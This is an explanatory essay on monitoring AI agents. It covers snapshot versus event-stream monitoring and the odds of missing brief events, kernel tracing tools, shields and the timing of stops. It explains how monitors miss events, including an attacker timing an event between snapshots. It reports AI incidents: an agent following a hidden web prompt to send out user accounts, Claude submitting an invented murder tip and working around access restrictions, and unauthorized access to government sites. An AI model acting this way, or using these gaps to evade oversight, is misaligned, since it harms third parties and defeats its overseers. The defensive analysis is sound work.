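The premise of No lost events is that anything important that happens between two checks is still visible at the next one. This is often true because many important changes last. A deleted file, for example, is still missing a minute later. The premise fails when an event ends before the next check but has lasting consequences. Suppose a colleague accidentally makes a confidential folder public for two seconds. A monitor that checks before and after finds the folder private both times, although a stranger may have copied the files.

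### Snapshots and event streams

Schneider and colleagues contrast synchronous environments, which wait for the agent, with real-time ones, which move on at a fixed interval whether or not the agent has chosen an action. If the interval is always long enough for the agent to choose, a real-time environment becomes synchronous. The distinction therefore depends on the agent's speed as well as on the environment. A page that refreshes once an hour is effectively synchronous for an agent that chooses an action in six seconds, but not if a person must approve the action and takes more than an hour to do so.

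A snapshot records the state at one moment, while an event stream records each change as it happens. Two snapshots of the confidential folder would both show "private", while an event stream would show "made public at 10:02:11" and "made private at 10:02:13". A version number would have advanced by two, so the monitor could tell that the folder had changed but not how. Software can work out every snapshot from the starting state and a complete event stream, but not the events from the snapshots.

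The browser observers in Jiang and colleagues' validator produce an event stream, so they record a banner even if it appears and disappears while the agent is thinking. The alternative is polling, which repeatedly reads the whole page. This uses more resources and can still miss the banner.

Event streams can have gaps too. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) discusses programs that fail to report some events, for instance when a system with strict deadlines switches off its monitor to save time.

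### How often a snapshot catches a brief event

Suppose a monitor takes a snapshot every *T* seconds, and an event lasts *d* seconds and then leaves no trace. Let *x* be the time from the start of the event to the next snapshot. If the event has nothing to do with the monitor's schedule, *x* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and *T*. The monitor catches the event only if *x* is at most *d*, so

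*P*(seen) = *d*/*T* if *d* < *T*, and 1 otherwise.

A monitor that takes a snapshot every 6.5 seconds, roughly the average gap in Xu's desktop tests, captures a one-second event about 15% of the time.

| Length of the event | Snapshot every 6.5 s | Snapshot every 16 s | Snapshot every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7.7% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 s | 15% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 s | 46% | 19% | 1% |
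| 10 s | 100% | 63% | 3.3% |

If 60 one-second events occur in an hour, snapshots every 6.5 seconds will miss about 51 of them.

A desktop agent's real chance of seeing a one-second event is probably lower, because Xu measured only the time from the screenshot to the click. In OSWorld, carrying out the action, waiting for the screen to settle and taking the next screenshot add about 2.6 seconds. That makes the full cycle about 9.1 seconds and lowers the chance to 11%. A monitor that also reads the screen just before each click gets two snapshots per cycle, which raises the chance to 22%. This extra check is therefore a good defence against changes that are still on the screen, but is likely to miss a brief change that disappears before it.

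Agents don't take snapshots at regular intervals. This makes no difference for an event shorter than every interval if *T* is the average interval. For longer events, uneven intervals lower the chance that a snapshot captures the event, because more events fall into the long gaps. If the intervals alternate between 2 and 11 seconds, snapshots capture a five-second event 54% of the time, compared with 77% for regular snapshots every 6.5 seconds.

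The formula does not apply to events that the agent's own action triggers, because their timing is tied to the snapshots. Google's sample code takes its screenshot a little over a second after each action. That screenshot will usually show a confirmation that appears at once and stays for four seconds, but never an error message that appears at once and fades after half a second. An attacker who knows the schedule can also start a brief event just after a snapshot, so that no snapshot captures it.

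When a change lasts, the main concern is how late the monitor detects it. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly the same ratio for a main agent that gives work to helper agents and hears back only when they finish. If a problem arises at a random point in a helper's run of *H* steps, the probability that the main agent can respond within δ steps is at most δ/*H*. For a run of 20 steps and a problem that needs a response within three, the probability is at most 15%.

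In another test, a helper lost access to a tool partway through its work. When the main agent checked every 5 steps instead of every 10 or 20, it recovered more often and responded sooner, but at a higher cost. When helpers could report problems themselves, the system recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. This is a strong result for a problem that helpers can easily recognize, since calls to a missing tool fail, but helpers cannot report a notice they never saw.

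### The longest interval that misses nothing

The formula also gives a condition for missing nothing, which is that *T* must be no longer than the shortest event. Runtime verification, the study of how to check a running program against stated rules, provides a way to calculate this limit for some programs. Many of its monitors run at every relevant change, which can slow a program down at unpredictable moments. Bonakdarpour, Navabpour and Fischmeister, in *Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, describe a monitor that wakes at a fixed interval instead. They calculate the longest safe interval as follows:

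1. List the instructions that change any value the rule depends on.
2. Map every path the program can take, and mark each instruction with the shortest time it can need.
3. Find the shortest possible time between two of the listed instructions. The monitor must sample at least this often.

In one example, a program reads a number and, if the number is odd, calculates two more values in consecutive instructions. If a rule depends on both values and each instruction takes one unit of time, the monitor has to sample every unit. With a longer interval, both values could change between two samples, and the samples wouldn't show which changed first.

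A monitor that samples this often produces the same verdict as one that checks every state, except on rules about what must happen in the next step. It can't test those rules because the program may take several steps between samples.

Checking at such short intervals adds a lot of overhead, so the researchers let the program save some values in a small history, which the monitor reads at its next check. In another example, a variable changes three times, with gaps of one and four time units. Saving the middle value lengthens the safe interval from one unit to five. The history is a small event stream, so even this method has to record events for the monitor to check less often.

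The method suits the control program of a machine. Most of its assumptions fail on a web page or a desktop.

| Assumption | Web page or desktop |
|---|---|
| The designer knows every path through the program | Code comes from many companies and may differ on each visit |
| One program changes the state, one instruction at a time | Scripts, servers, other programs and people can all change it at once |
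| Changes have a known minimum distance in time | A script can add and remove an element within milliseconds |
| The monitor finishes one check before the next is due | A large model may need seconds to interpret a screenshot |
| The program stops while the monitor reads its state | The page or desktop keeps running |

Even control systems can fall short of these conditions. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) considers machines in which a monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when the risk rises. Several relevant changes may occur between two samples, and computing time can be too limited to sample often enough to rule this out. In the paper's example, a monitor that sampled at a quarter of the intended rate could miss a rise in risk and switch controllers too late.

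A display that redraws 60 times a second cannot show anything for less than a sixtieth of a second, so a recording of every frame would contain every visible event. But a gap of 6.5 seconds between checks contains 390 frames, so simple software would have to compare them and pass only a few to a large model. The recording would also miss anything that never reaches the screen, such as the two seconds in which the folder was public.

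### Estimating what happened in a gap

If a monitor cannot avoid gaps, it can try to estimate what happened in them. Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, do this with a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that a system moves between states nobody can observe directly, and that each state produces events with certain probabilities. Software learns these probabilities from complete recordings. When it later reaches a gap, it weights every event that could have occurred there by its probability, and uses the results to calculate how likely it is that the system obeyed the rule.

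One example is a Mars rover that receives commands from Earth. Each command should eventually lead to a report of success, with no report of failure before it. In one illustrative model, after the rover passes a command to an instrument, the next event is a result with probability 0.93, and a result is a success with probability 0.97. If the monitor records the command going to the instrument and then misses one event, the missed event was a success with probability 0.93 × 0.97, or about 90%. Later events can raise or lower this estimate.

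The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated recordings, using half to learn the model and half to evaluate it. They hid 47% of the events. The estimated probabilities differed from the actual share of rule-abiding recordings by about 2 percentage points on average. Checking the remaining events as if nothing were missing gave an average error of about 31 points.

The test gave the method two advantages that a monitor on a website would rarely have. The software had the location of each gap and the number of events missing from it, and the researchers used the complete recordings to match each missing event to the right command. A website monitor would also need complete recordings of similar pages, and those pages would have to keep behaving as they did in the recordings.

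Rare events are also a problem for estimation. If a page warns about obstructed seats once in a thousand visits, a good model will estimate that a gap probably contained no warning, which is correct on average but doesn't help the person who buys an obstructed seat. Estimation is therefore better for auditing many runs, such as finding out how often agents break a rule, than for deciding whether one payment should go ahead.

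### Effects that come after the action

Events between checks have two main sources. Other people, programs and agents change state they share with the agent, as when a colleague changes who can open a folder, and the agent's own earlier actions can take effect late. The owner of the state can often detect changes by others by comparing versions when the agent next acts. This may not work for late effects, because the agent may not act again.

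Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a backup program's settings. The agent misreads the unit and changes the time for keeping old backups from 30 days to 3. The monitor sees a small edit to the right file and approves it at 3 p.m. The agent finishes its work five minutes later. At 2 a.m., the backup program reads its settings as usual and deletes 27 days of backups.

The edit passed every check discussed so far. It reached the intended file, nobody had changed that file in the meantime, and the software could have compared versions and saved the file in one step. The effect that mattered was the deletion 11 hours later. It did not fall at an action boundary, because the agent was no longer running. The check-use gap was 11 hours when measured to the deletion.

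An agent's action can have late effects. A command may start a background process that keeps changing files after the command returns. An agent may also schedule a job for the following week, or write a template or settings file that another program uses later. In each case, the monitor checks the command or the text, but the later operations do not pass through the agent's software.

A monitor could try to predict these effects when it checks the edit, but that requires knowing which programs read the file and what they do with it. The backup program is in a better position to prevent the harm. It could refuse to delete more than a few days of backups at once without a person's confirmation, which would work no matter who had changed the settings.

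An agent may also never learn whether its action took effect, as with the invoice payment whose confirmation never arrived. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models on 12 tasks that required a change, such as a booking. The first attempt returned an unclear status, and the change had actually gone through in half of the runs.

| What the agent was told | What had happened | Runs completed |
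|---|---|---|
| A normal reply | The reply was accurate | 70 of 180 |
| An unclear status | The change had taken effect | 67 of 180 |
| An unclear status | The change had not taken effect | 14 of 180 |

In 235 of the 310 runs where agents received the unclear status, they neither successfully looked up the current state nor successfully retried. The two rows with an unclear status suggest that many agents carried on as if the change had worked, which was harmless only when it had. Zhu and colleagues classified the agents' responses after seeing the results, and they did not test proprietary models.

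The booking stayed missing, so a monitor could have found the problem at any time by looking at the bookings. But a monitor that checks only proposed actions has nothing to check when the agent fails to follow up. To catch this, it would have to check the state of the environment when the agent claims to have finished, or after a set time.

### Agents in a world that does not wait

Most tests of agents pause the environment while the agent thinks, so they cannot measure how it copes with events that occur during that time. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, removes this pause. Its 1,120 scenarios take place on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The simulated clock advances by the time the model takes to respond, and scheduled events still happen during that time.

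The simulator logs every event but notifies the agent of only some. A notification policy selects these events, and the software adds them to the agent's input just before the model's next turn, so the agent receives them after a delay. By default, the policy selects only high-priority events, and the agent can find the rest only by opening the relevant app.

Some events depend on what the agent does. *SCLATE* (2026), which reproduces Gaia2's scenarios on another platform, gives the example of a reply that arrives a set time after the agent's message. In one of Gaia2's time-sensitive tasks, the agent must ask colleagues who will order a taxi, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. An agent that acts too early or too late fails, even if it understands the request.

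GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1%, but completed none of the time-sensitive tasks. It did better on them with less reasoning, scoring 2.3% on the low setting and 5.2% on the minimal one. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the models' response time, GPT-5's score on these tasks rose from 0% to 34.4% on the high setting, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow responses therefore caused a large part of the failures, though both models still failed most of these tasks when response time wasn't counted.

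Those models date from 2025, and newer ones have done better. Feng and colleagues published scores in October 2026 for a smaller set with 32 time-sensitive tasks.

| Model | Time-sensitive tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 0% | Froger and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | Froger and colleagues |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | Froger and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21.9% | Feng and colleagues |
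| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | Feng and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.1% | Feng and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash with helpers that report problems | 37.5% | Feng and colleagues |

One task in the smaller set is worth about three percentage points, so the differences among the newer models mean little. The two sets of tasks also differ, but the improvement since 2025 is probably real. Extra coordination did not always help. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 25.0% to between 0% and 18.8% under five other systems that divide the work among several agents.

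Games put agents under much greater time pressure. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models play a shooting game that either waited for each response or advanced every 40 milliseconds. In the single-player level, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.93 out of 1 when the game waited and 0.16 when it did not. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.38 to 0.12. A simple rule-based bot with almost no delay scored 0.37 in both versions, so it beat both models when the game did not wait.

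Old information explains only part of this drop. Each response controls the character for one step, and the character then stands still until the next response. Gemini typically took 3.2 seconds to respond, so it acted in only about one of every 80 steps. Its score would have fallen even if each action had still been right when it arrived. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark based on a bomb-defusal game, also offers a version that pauses while the model responds, so researchers can separate slow reasoning from bad reasoning.

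Training can help agents cope with environments that change while they think. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) proposed combining quick reactions with longer planning in one agent. Schneider and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide how long to think in the games Frogger and Snake. The game moved on each time the model had produced a set number of tokens. When they cut this number from 400 to 50, a model trained only on games that pause while it thinks lost at least 97% of its reward, and their own model lost 18% on the kinds of task it had trained on.

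The part of the method most relevant to lost events adds each new state of the game to the model's input while the model is still reasoning, instead of only after it has acted. On familiar Snake tasks with 200 tokens per step, this raised the reward from 0.56 to 0.94. With 50 tokens per step, it raised the reward only from 0.55 to 0.60, and the model needed gradually increasing time pressure during training to reach 0.85. Receiving events promptly is therefore of limited use to an agent that has not learned to act on them quickly.

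All these benchmarks measure whether the agent succeeds. Gaia2's scoring software compares the agent's changes with a reference list and checks whether they came at the right time. It agreed with human judgments in 98% of 450 runs, but it does not test whether a monitor would have noticed the events along the way. For example, an agent may fail by ordering the taxi too late even though any monitor could have read the colleague's reply. It may also complete a task although both it and its monitor missed a warning.

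Gaia2 would be a good way to measure this because it already logs every event and lets researchers choose what the agent receives. They could add brief but important events, give one monitor a snapshot before each action and another the full log, and count the events each monitor reports. If the premise of No lost events were true, the monitor with snapshots would miss nothing the other found.

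## What continuous monitoring requires

Monitoring is continuous if it records every declared part of the state without gaps, so that the value of each part at any moment can be worked out from the record. If a confidential folder becomes public for two seconds, a monitor that takes snapshots can miss it. A continuous monitor would catch it, but only if the folder's permissions are among the declared parts.

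The word "declared" matters because nobody can record everything. A monitor may continuously record who can open a folder but keep no record of its contents. A claim of continuous monitoring therefore means little without a list of what the monitor covers.

Monitoring is continuous if nothing is missing from the record, even if the record arrives five seconds late. But the check and the effect are still separate steps, and the environment can change between them. A monitor with a perfect record of a ticket's price can still approve a purchase just before the price rises, and only the shop can rule that out.

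### One requirement for each premise

The argument for checking each action had five premises. Each way a premise can fail points to something a continuous monitor needs.

| Premise | How it fails | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | The monitor gets a click or a screenshot that lacks the relevant fact | A sensor at the component that owns the fact |
| Reference | The action lands on something else | A link from each change to the actions and approvals it affects |
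| Validity | A price or permission changes after the check | Written safety conditions that pick out the changes that matter |
| No lost events | An event ends before the next check | A complete, ordered record that shows when events are missing |
| Time | The refusal comes after the harm | A stop that works before the harm becomes permanent |

A monitor must link events to the actions and approvals they might affect. If a spending limit changes while 30 orders are waiting, the monitor has to identify which orders depend on that limit. Shajari proposes a graph of such dependencies. When something changes, the software looks up which approvals the change might affect and re-evaluates only those. This keeps the work manageable, but the software will miss any dependency that nobody declared.

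Numbering the events makes gaps easy to detect. If events 41, 42 and 44 arrive, the monitor can detect that event 43 was lost. Reading the state again gives the current value but not what happened in between, so for an action that must not follow an interruption, such as restarting a conveyor, the monitor should treat the gap as a possible interruption. Numbering does not help if the sensor fails completely, because a failed sensor and an unchanged folder both produce no events. If the sensor also sends a short "still running" message every second, the monitor can distinguish the two.

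Events from different owners are harder to put in order. Suppose one service records that a manager withdrew an approval, and another records a payment with a timestamp 5 milliseconds later. If their clocks may differ by 20 milliseconds, the timestamps do not show which event came first. Each owner can number its own events, but the order between owners is certain only if they exchange messages about it, for example by including the number of the latest approval event in the payment record.

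### Where to put the sensors

The obvious sensor for a browser agent is a page observer, which reports changes to the page as they happen. It can miss changes in position, in some attributes and in frames from other websites. Even a perfect one would continuously record only the page, not the price on the shop's server.

The best sensor is usually the owner's change log. Many databases write every change to a log in order, so a monitor that reads the log gets each change's old value, new value and position in the sequence. A change log covers only what its owner stores. It may also identify the account that made a change without showing whether a person or an agent was using that account.

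Notifications are easier to obtain, since many services send a message when a file or record changes. But a service may combine several changes into one message, and a message can get lost. A message that a folder's settings have changed may also arrive after the folder has been made public and then private again. Notifications are therefore safer to use as a prompt to read the log than as the record itself.

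Operating-system tracing covers what an agent does on its own computer. On Linux, it usually relies on eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel when particular events happen, such as a process starting or opening a file. Before loading one of these programs, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. If an agent runs a script that starts other programs, tracing can record those programs even if the agent's own log contains only "run script".

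Tracing also misses some changes, such as a shop raising a price, because they cause no activity in the kernel of the agent's computer. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists local activity that its tracer misses too, including file edits that a program makes through memory and requests that it sends through io_uring, a faster Linux interface for reading and writing.

### Tracing agents through the kernel

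In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined two streams of events. One contains the agent's conversation with its model, which the software reads just before encryption and just after decryption. The other contains what the agent and the programs it starts do on the computer. AgentSight links the two streams with three clues:

1. **Ancestry:** the agent, or a program that the agent started, performed the action.
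2. **Timing:** the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response from the model.
3. **Content:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the action.

A second model then checks the combined record for problems. In one test, a project's instructions led a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. In other tests, the system detected an agent repeating a failing web search, and it found delays among six coding agents waiting for each other's files.

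These are single cases that the researchers set up or chose, so they show what the system can detect but not how often it misses something. The timing clue would fail for late effects, such as the deletion of old backups by the backup program 11 hours after an agent changed that program's settings. The ancestry clue would fail there too, because the agent had not started the program.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with labels. When the agent sends its model a new prompt, the software creates a label for that exchange. The label passes to any program the agent starts and to any file that program writes. An unrelated program that opens the file hours later also receives the label.

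Bao and colleagues tested this with an agent that installed a scheduled job. An hour later, the system's scheduler ran the job, which opened a connection that would let an attacker control the computer. The scheduler was not part of the agent's family of programs, but the label on the job's script led back to the exchange that had produced it. In a second test, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a project file and a later session followed it, and the labels connected the two sessions.

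In the backup example, the label would pass from the settings file to the backup program at 2 a.m., connecting the program to the agent's edit. However, Bao and colleagues' list of operations includes opening and writing files but not deleting them, so the record might still lack the deletion.

Labels can also spread too far. If every program that touches a labeled file passes the label on, much of the system may soon carry it. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording only a reference to the old one. The researchers have not measured how often their labels create false links or miss real ones. The software does mark messages it captured incompletely, which is necessary for a trustworthy record.

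Agent-Warden tracks only processes and files, not prompts. In its main test, a script wrote and renamed a file, and an independent program later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, on two kinds of processor and with two ways of storing its file labels. An ordinary application log of the same work covered only the agent's own software. Cui and colleagues used a fixed script with a known result, so the perfect score shows that the method is repeatable, not that it can handle unfamiliar behavior. The file labels disappear when the computer restarts, and sometimes when memory runs short. A monitor that needs to link a file to an action weeks later would have to store them on disk.

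These systems report events but do not prevent them. Linux's security hooks make prevention possible by letting an eBPF program "deny an operation before it proceeds" (*ContractWarden*, 2026). *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the kernel to enforce written rules, such as one that blocks an agent from committing code (saving it to the project's history) until the tests have passed. The rule still applies if the agent puts the commit command inside a script, where a monitor that checks only tool calls would miss it. When ActPlane blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behavior that occurred without it.

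| System | What the researchers ran | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Three coding tasks | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentLoupe | Three coding tasks | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Rapid bursts of process and file activity | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| ActPlane | Agent tasks, and compiling the Linux kernel | 1.9% for agent tasks, up to 8.4% for compiling |

The AgentSight and AgentLoupe figures come from three and five runs per task, respectively, so small differences mean little. Still, the range of figures suggests that processing time is rarely a good reason to avoid tracing an agent. Working out what the events mean is harder.

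### From system calls to what the agent was doing

An operating system records an agent's work as system calls, such as "open this file" or "connect to this address". *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for securing agents, points out that these calls do not show higher-level actions such as "send email" or "query database". It therefore treats monitoring in the kernel, which handles these calls, as a backstop. The kernel can reliably block connections to a certain address, but it lacks the context to determine whether a particular email is what the user wanted.

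The same call can be right or wrong depending on the user's request. Adding a job to the system's schedule is correct if the user asked for a nightly report but alarming if they asked for a spelling check. A monitor therefore has to connect the call to the request and then judge whether the two fit. Labels help with the first step, but the second still depends on a person, a written rule or another model, any of which can be wrong even with a complete record.

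Written rules give more predictable results, but many are too vague for software to apply directly. Zheng, Wu and colleagues examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. They found 1,361 rules about what an agent should or should not do.

| What it takes to check the rule | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| Judging reasoning, communication or style | 17% |
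| Reading the contents of files | 38% |
| One event, such as a command | 29% |
| Several events, such as tests before a commit | 16% |

ActPlane can enforce the last two groups, or about 45% of the rules. But even a rule in those groups may leave out necessary details. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" does not include the command that runs the tests. Only 26% of the rules that involve something a computer can observe included every necessary command and path, and about 5% of the rules about several events did. A continuous record would be most useful for these multi-event rules, because no single check can show whether the agent followed them.

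ActPlane lets the agent fill in the details, since the agent has already read the project. The agent can add rules but cannot weaken those the operator loaded before it started. This is a sensible division, though Zheng, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's own rules only help a cooperative agent comply. A rule can also be too narrow, as when one that blocks the program "git" does not block a different program that does the same thing. The kernel would still record the files that program writes and the connections it makes.

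### Stopping the action in time

A complete record and a correct judgment are of little use if the stop comes too late. Let *T*<sub>detect</sub> be the time from the start of a harmful action until the monitor receives the relevant event, *T*<sub>decide</sub> the time it then takes to decide, and *T*<sub>stop</sub> the time the stop takes to work. Let *T*<sub>harm</sub> be the time from the start of the action to its first irreversible effect. The premise of Time holds if

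*T*<sub>detect</sub> + *T*<sub>decide</sub> + *T*<sub>stop</sub> < *T*<sub>harm</sub>.

The table shows this calculation for three kinds of action, using illustrative times. In each case, a model takes 5 seconds to decide and a person takes 10 minutes.

| Action | Who decides | Detect, decide and stop | Time to irreversible effect | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant payment | Model | 6 seconds | 2 seconds | No |
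| Payment with a one-minute hold | Model | 6 seconds | 62 seconds | Yes |
| Payment with a one-minute hold | Person | About 10 minutes | 62 seconds | No |
| File deletion, backups kept for 30 days | Person, in a weekly review | Up to about 7 days | About 29 days | Yes |
| File deletion, backups kept for 3 days | Person, in a weekly review | Up to about 7 days | About 2.5 days | No |
| Email sent at once | Model | 6 seconds | 1 second | No |
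| Email with a 30-second hold | Model | 6 seconds | 31 seconds | Yes |

Holding the payment would help more than using a faster model. Cutting the decision time from 5 seconds to 2 would still leave a total delay of 3 seconds, too long for an instant payment. A one-minute hold would leave plenty of time even for the slower model.

The deadline for catching the file deletion depends on the last backup. Suppose the backup program runs at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes a folder at 3 p.m. on a Friday. Files in the folder at 2 a.m. remain recoverable until that backup expires. Anything added later that day is lost at once, unless the system has a recycle bin. If backups last only three days, the Friday copy expires at 2 a.m. on Monday, a few hours before anyone is back at work to notice. An agent that shortens how long backups are kept also leaves less time to catch its other mistakes.

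A message to someone outside the company can't be undone once it is sent, so holding it is usually the only way to gain time. The monitor has to keep checking the facts the message relies on until the message is sent.

The monitor has to meet the deadline even when it is slow, and its average response time may not show whether it does. Suppose a build produces 80 events a second and the monitor can process 50. After a minute, 1,800 events are waiting, so a new event will wait 36 seconds. The monitor would miss the deadline for the held email, even though it normally needs only 6 seconds.

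The software's default when the monitor doesn't answer therefore matters. If it sends the email after 30 seconds unless the monitor objects, an overloaded monitor in effect approves everything, whereas if it waits for a "yes", overload only causes delay. Waiting is the safer default for irreversible actions. A blocking check at the action boundary waits in this way, so the inequality holds for any harm the check can predict. For harm that becomes apparent only after the action has started, the monitor still has to respond before the deadline.

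### Acting safely on old observations

Every observation is a little old by the time a monitor uses it. A monitor can allow for this if there is a limit to what could have changed since. Researchers in control theory do this with shields, programs that block or replace an action that could lead to an unsafe state. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extended shields to handle delayed observations and tested them in a grid world and a driving simulator.

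In simplified form, such a shield works as follows:

1. It starts from the last state it observed.
2. It adds the actions that the agent has taken since then, and everything that the environment could have done in the meantime. The result is a set of possible current states, *R*.
3. It allows a new action *a* only if the action is safe in every one of them.

Write next(*s*, *a*) for all the states that could follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and *W* for the states from which the shield can still avoid harm. The shield allows *a* only if

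next(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W* for every *s* in *R*.

The next state must be harmless and must also leave the agent a way to avoid later harm. A car that is one meter from a wall at full speed has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Suppose a car travels at 10 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. If its observations are 0.2 seconds old, it may already be 2 meters closer to the wall than they show, so the shield has to start braking when the observed distance is 12 meters.

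The same reasoning can apply to an agent that shares a budget. Suppose the last reading, from two seconds ago, showed $100, and the agent has since sent a $15 order. Other agents can spend at most $10 a second, and a new order takes one second to arrive. In the worst case, 100 − 15 − 3 × 10 = $55 will be left when the new order arrives, so the shield allows an order of up to $55. If the reading were eight seconds old, the worst case would be 100 − 15 − 9 × 10 = −$5, and the shield would allow no order.

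The validity horizon and the shield both depend on knowing how much the environment can change. The validity horizon uses this bound to decide how long an approval lasts. A shield also accounts for actions the agent has sent that haven't taken effect yet, and it requires a safe next move. A ticket shop can raise its price by any amount at any time, so a strict shield would never let the agent buy. The agent then needs the shop to enforce its price limit.

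### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A blocking monitor makes the agent wait, while a later review lets the agent work and checks the record for problems. AI companies used both in 2026, and several incidents show how long later review can take.

Anthropic added a blocking monitor to its riskier evaluations, a classifier that stops attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside partners who test its models' hacking abilities to monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The partners' monitor must receive a written description of what the exercise permits, so that it can check the models' activity against it.

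Later reviews do not slow the agent down, they can draw on the whole task instead of one action, and a company can repeat them when it has a better detector. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company found its models' first three known cases of unauthorized access by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained the fourth case. Anthropic then ran a quick scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it picked out. The wider search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

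The fourth case shows why it matters to state what a review covers, since a complete record is useful only if somebody reads the relevant part. The transcript existed, but the company had not included it in the search.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less serious behavior, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and did not name the organizations involved. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), one such form collected tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used it to submit an invented eyewitness account on July 18. Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on September 28.

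OpenAI had a similar delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization during training and evaluation in June. One was a site for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the access happened on June 18, OpenAI found it in mid-August while reviewing earlier activity after another incident, and the company emailed the responsible agency on September 10.

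| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| False murder tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
| Medicare statistics site (OpenAI) | June 18 | Mid-August | About 8 weeks |
| Fourth case of unauthorized access (Anthropic) | January | August | About 7 months |

These delays are millions of seconds long. Whether a model needs 2 or 20 seconds to judge an event makes no difference if nobody examines the event for two months. In the Medicare case, the delay continued after detection. OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the access, and only the agency could repair its server. When the harm is in someone else's system, *T*<sub>stop</sub> in the inequality should include the time needed to tell them.

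The incidents are good evidence against relying on later reviews alone, but they do not show that checks at the action boundary are insufficient. The tip was already false when Claude submitted it, and not because the page had changed. A competent check of that action could have stopped it. Continuous monitoring improves on such a check only when the relevant event happens between actions or the effect comes later.

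### When a recheck and an undo are enough

Continuous monitoring can also use more resources than the harm it prevents would justify. If an action is easy to reverse, it may take less work to check the environment again just before acting and undo the occasional mistake.

Suppose a coding agent makes 10,000 edits, 10 of them go wrong despite the recheck, and a person needs 5 minutes to find and undo each one, or 50 minutes in total. A continuous monitor that raised a false alarm on 1% of the edits would produce about 100 false alarms. Checking them at 2 minutes each would take 200 minutes, which is more time than the monitor would save even if it caught every mistake. But if one of the 10 mistakes would permanently destroy a week's work, a monitor that caught it in time would save time overall.

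Undoing an agent's work on its own computer has become fast. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, a system that saves and restores an agent's environment in a few milliseconds by storing only what has changed. Another system wraps each action in a reversible unit. It restored the earlier state every time in its own tests. YoloFS keeps file changes separate at first so that a person can correct them later. Its developers argue that users otherwise have to choose between giving an agent free access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

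Undoing an action restores the earlier state but does not reverse all of the action's effects. Making the confidential folder private again does not recover a copy that a stranger has downloaded. If a second agent has already used a wrong setting to configure ten servers, restoring the settings file does not fix those servers. The time inequality also applies to undoing, because somebody has to notice the mistake before the saved state expires, though that deadline is often days away instead of seconds.

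Continuous monitoring also requires people's attention. If a monitor examines 10,000 events a day, 5 of them are harmful and it wrongly flags 1% of the rest, people receive about 100 false alarms for at most 5 real ones. They may soon stop looking closely. Anthropic found that people reviewing problems its automated monitors had flagged in training environments sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments remained in use longer than they should have. Precise safety conditions reduce this burden, because the monitor can then record every change but alert a person only when a condition fails.

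Recording also affects privacy. AgentSight and AgentLoupe read conversations between an agent and its model in unencrypted form, which can contain customers' messages, medical details or passwords from files that the agent opened. Both systems then pass their records to another model for analysis. If an outside company runs that model, the data leave the operator's control. A continuous screen recording would also include messages from colleagues who never agreed to be recorded.

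Operators can limit these demands by recording only a small, declared part of the state. For an agent that orders supplies, the monitor might need the spending limit, the approvals and the status of each order. The systems that store those facts can send every change to the monitor, so there is no need to record the screen.
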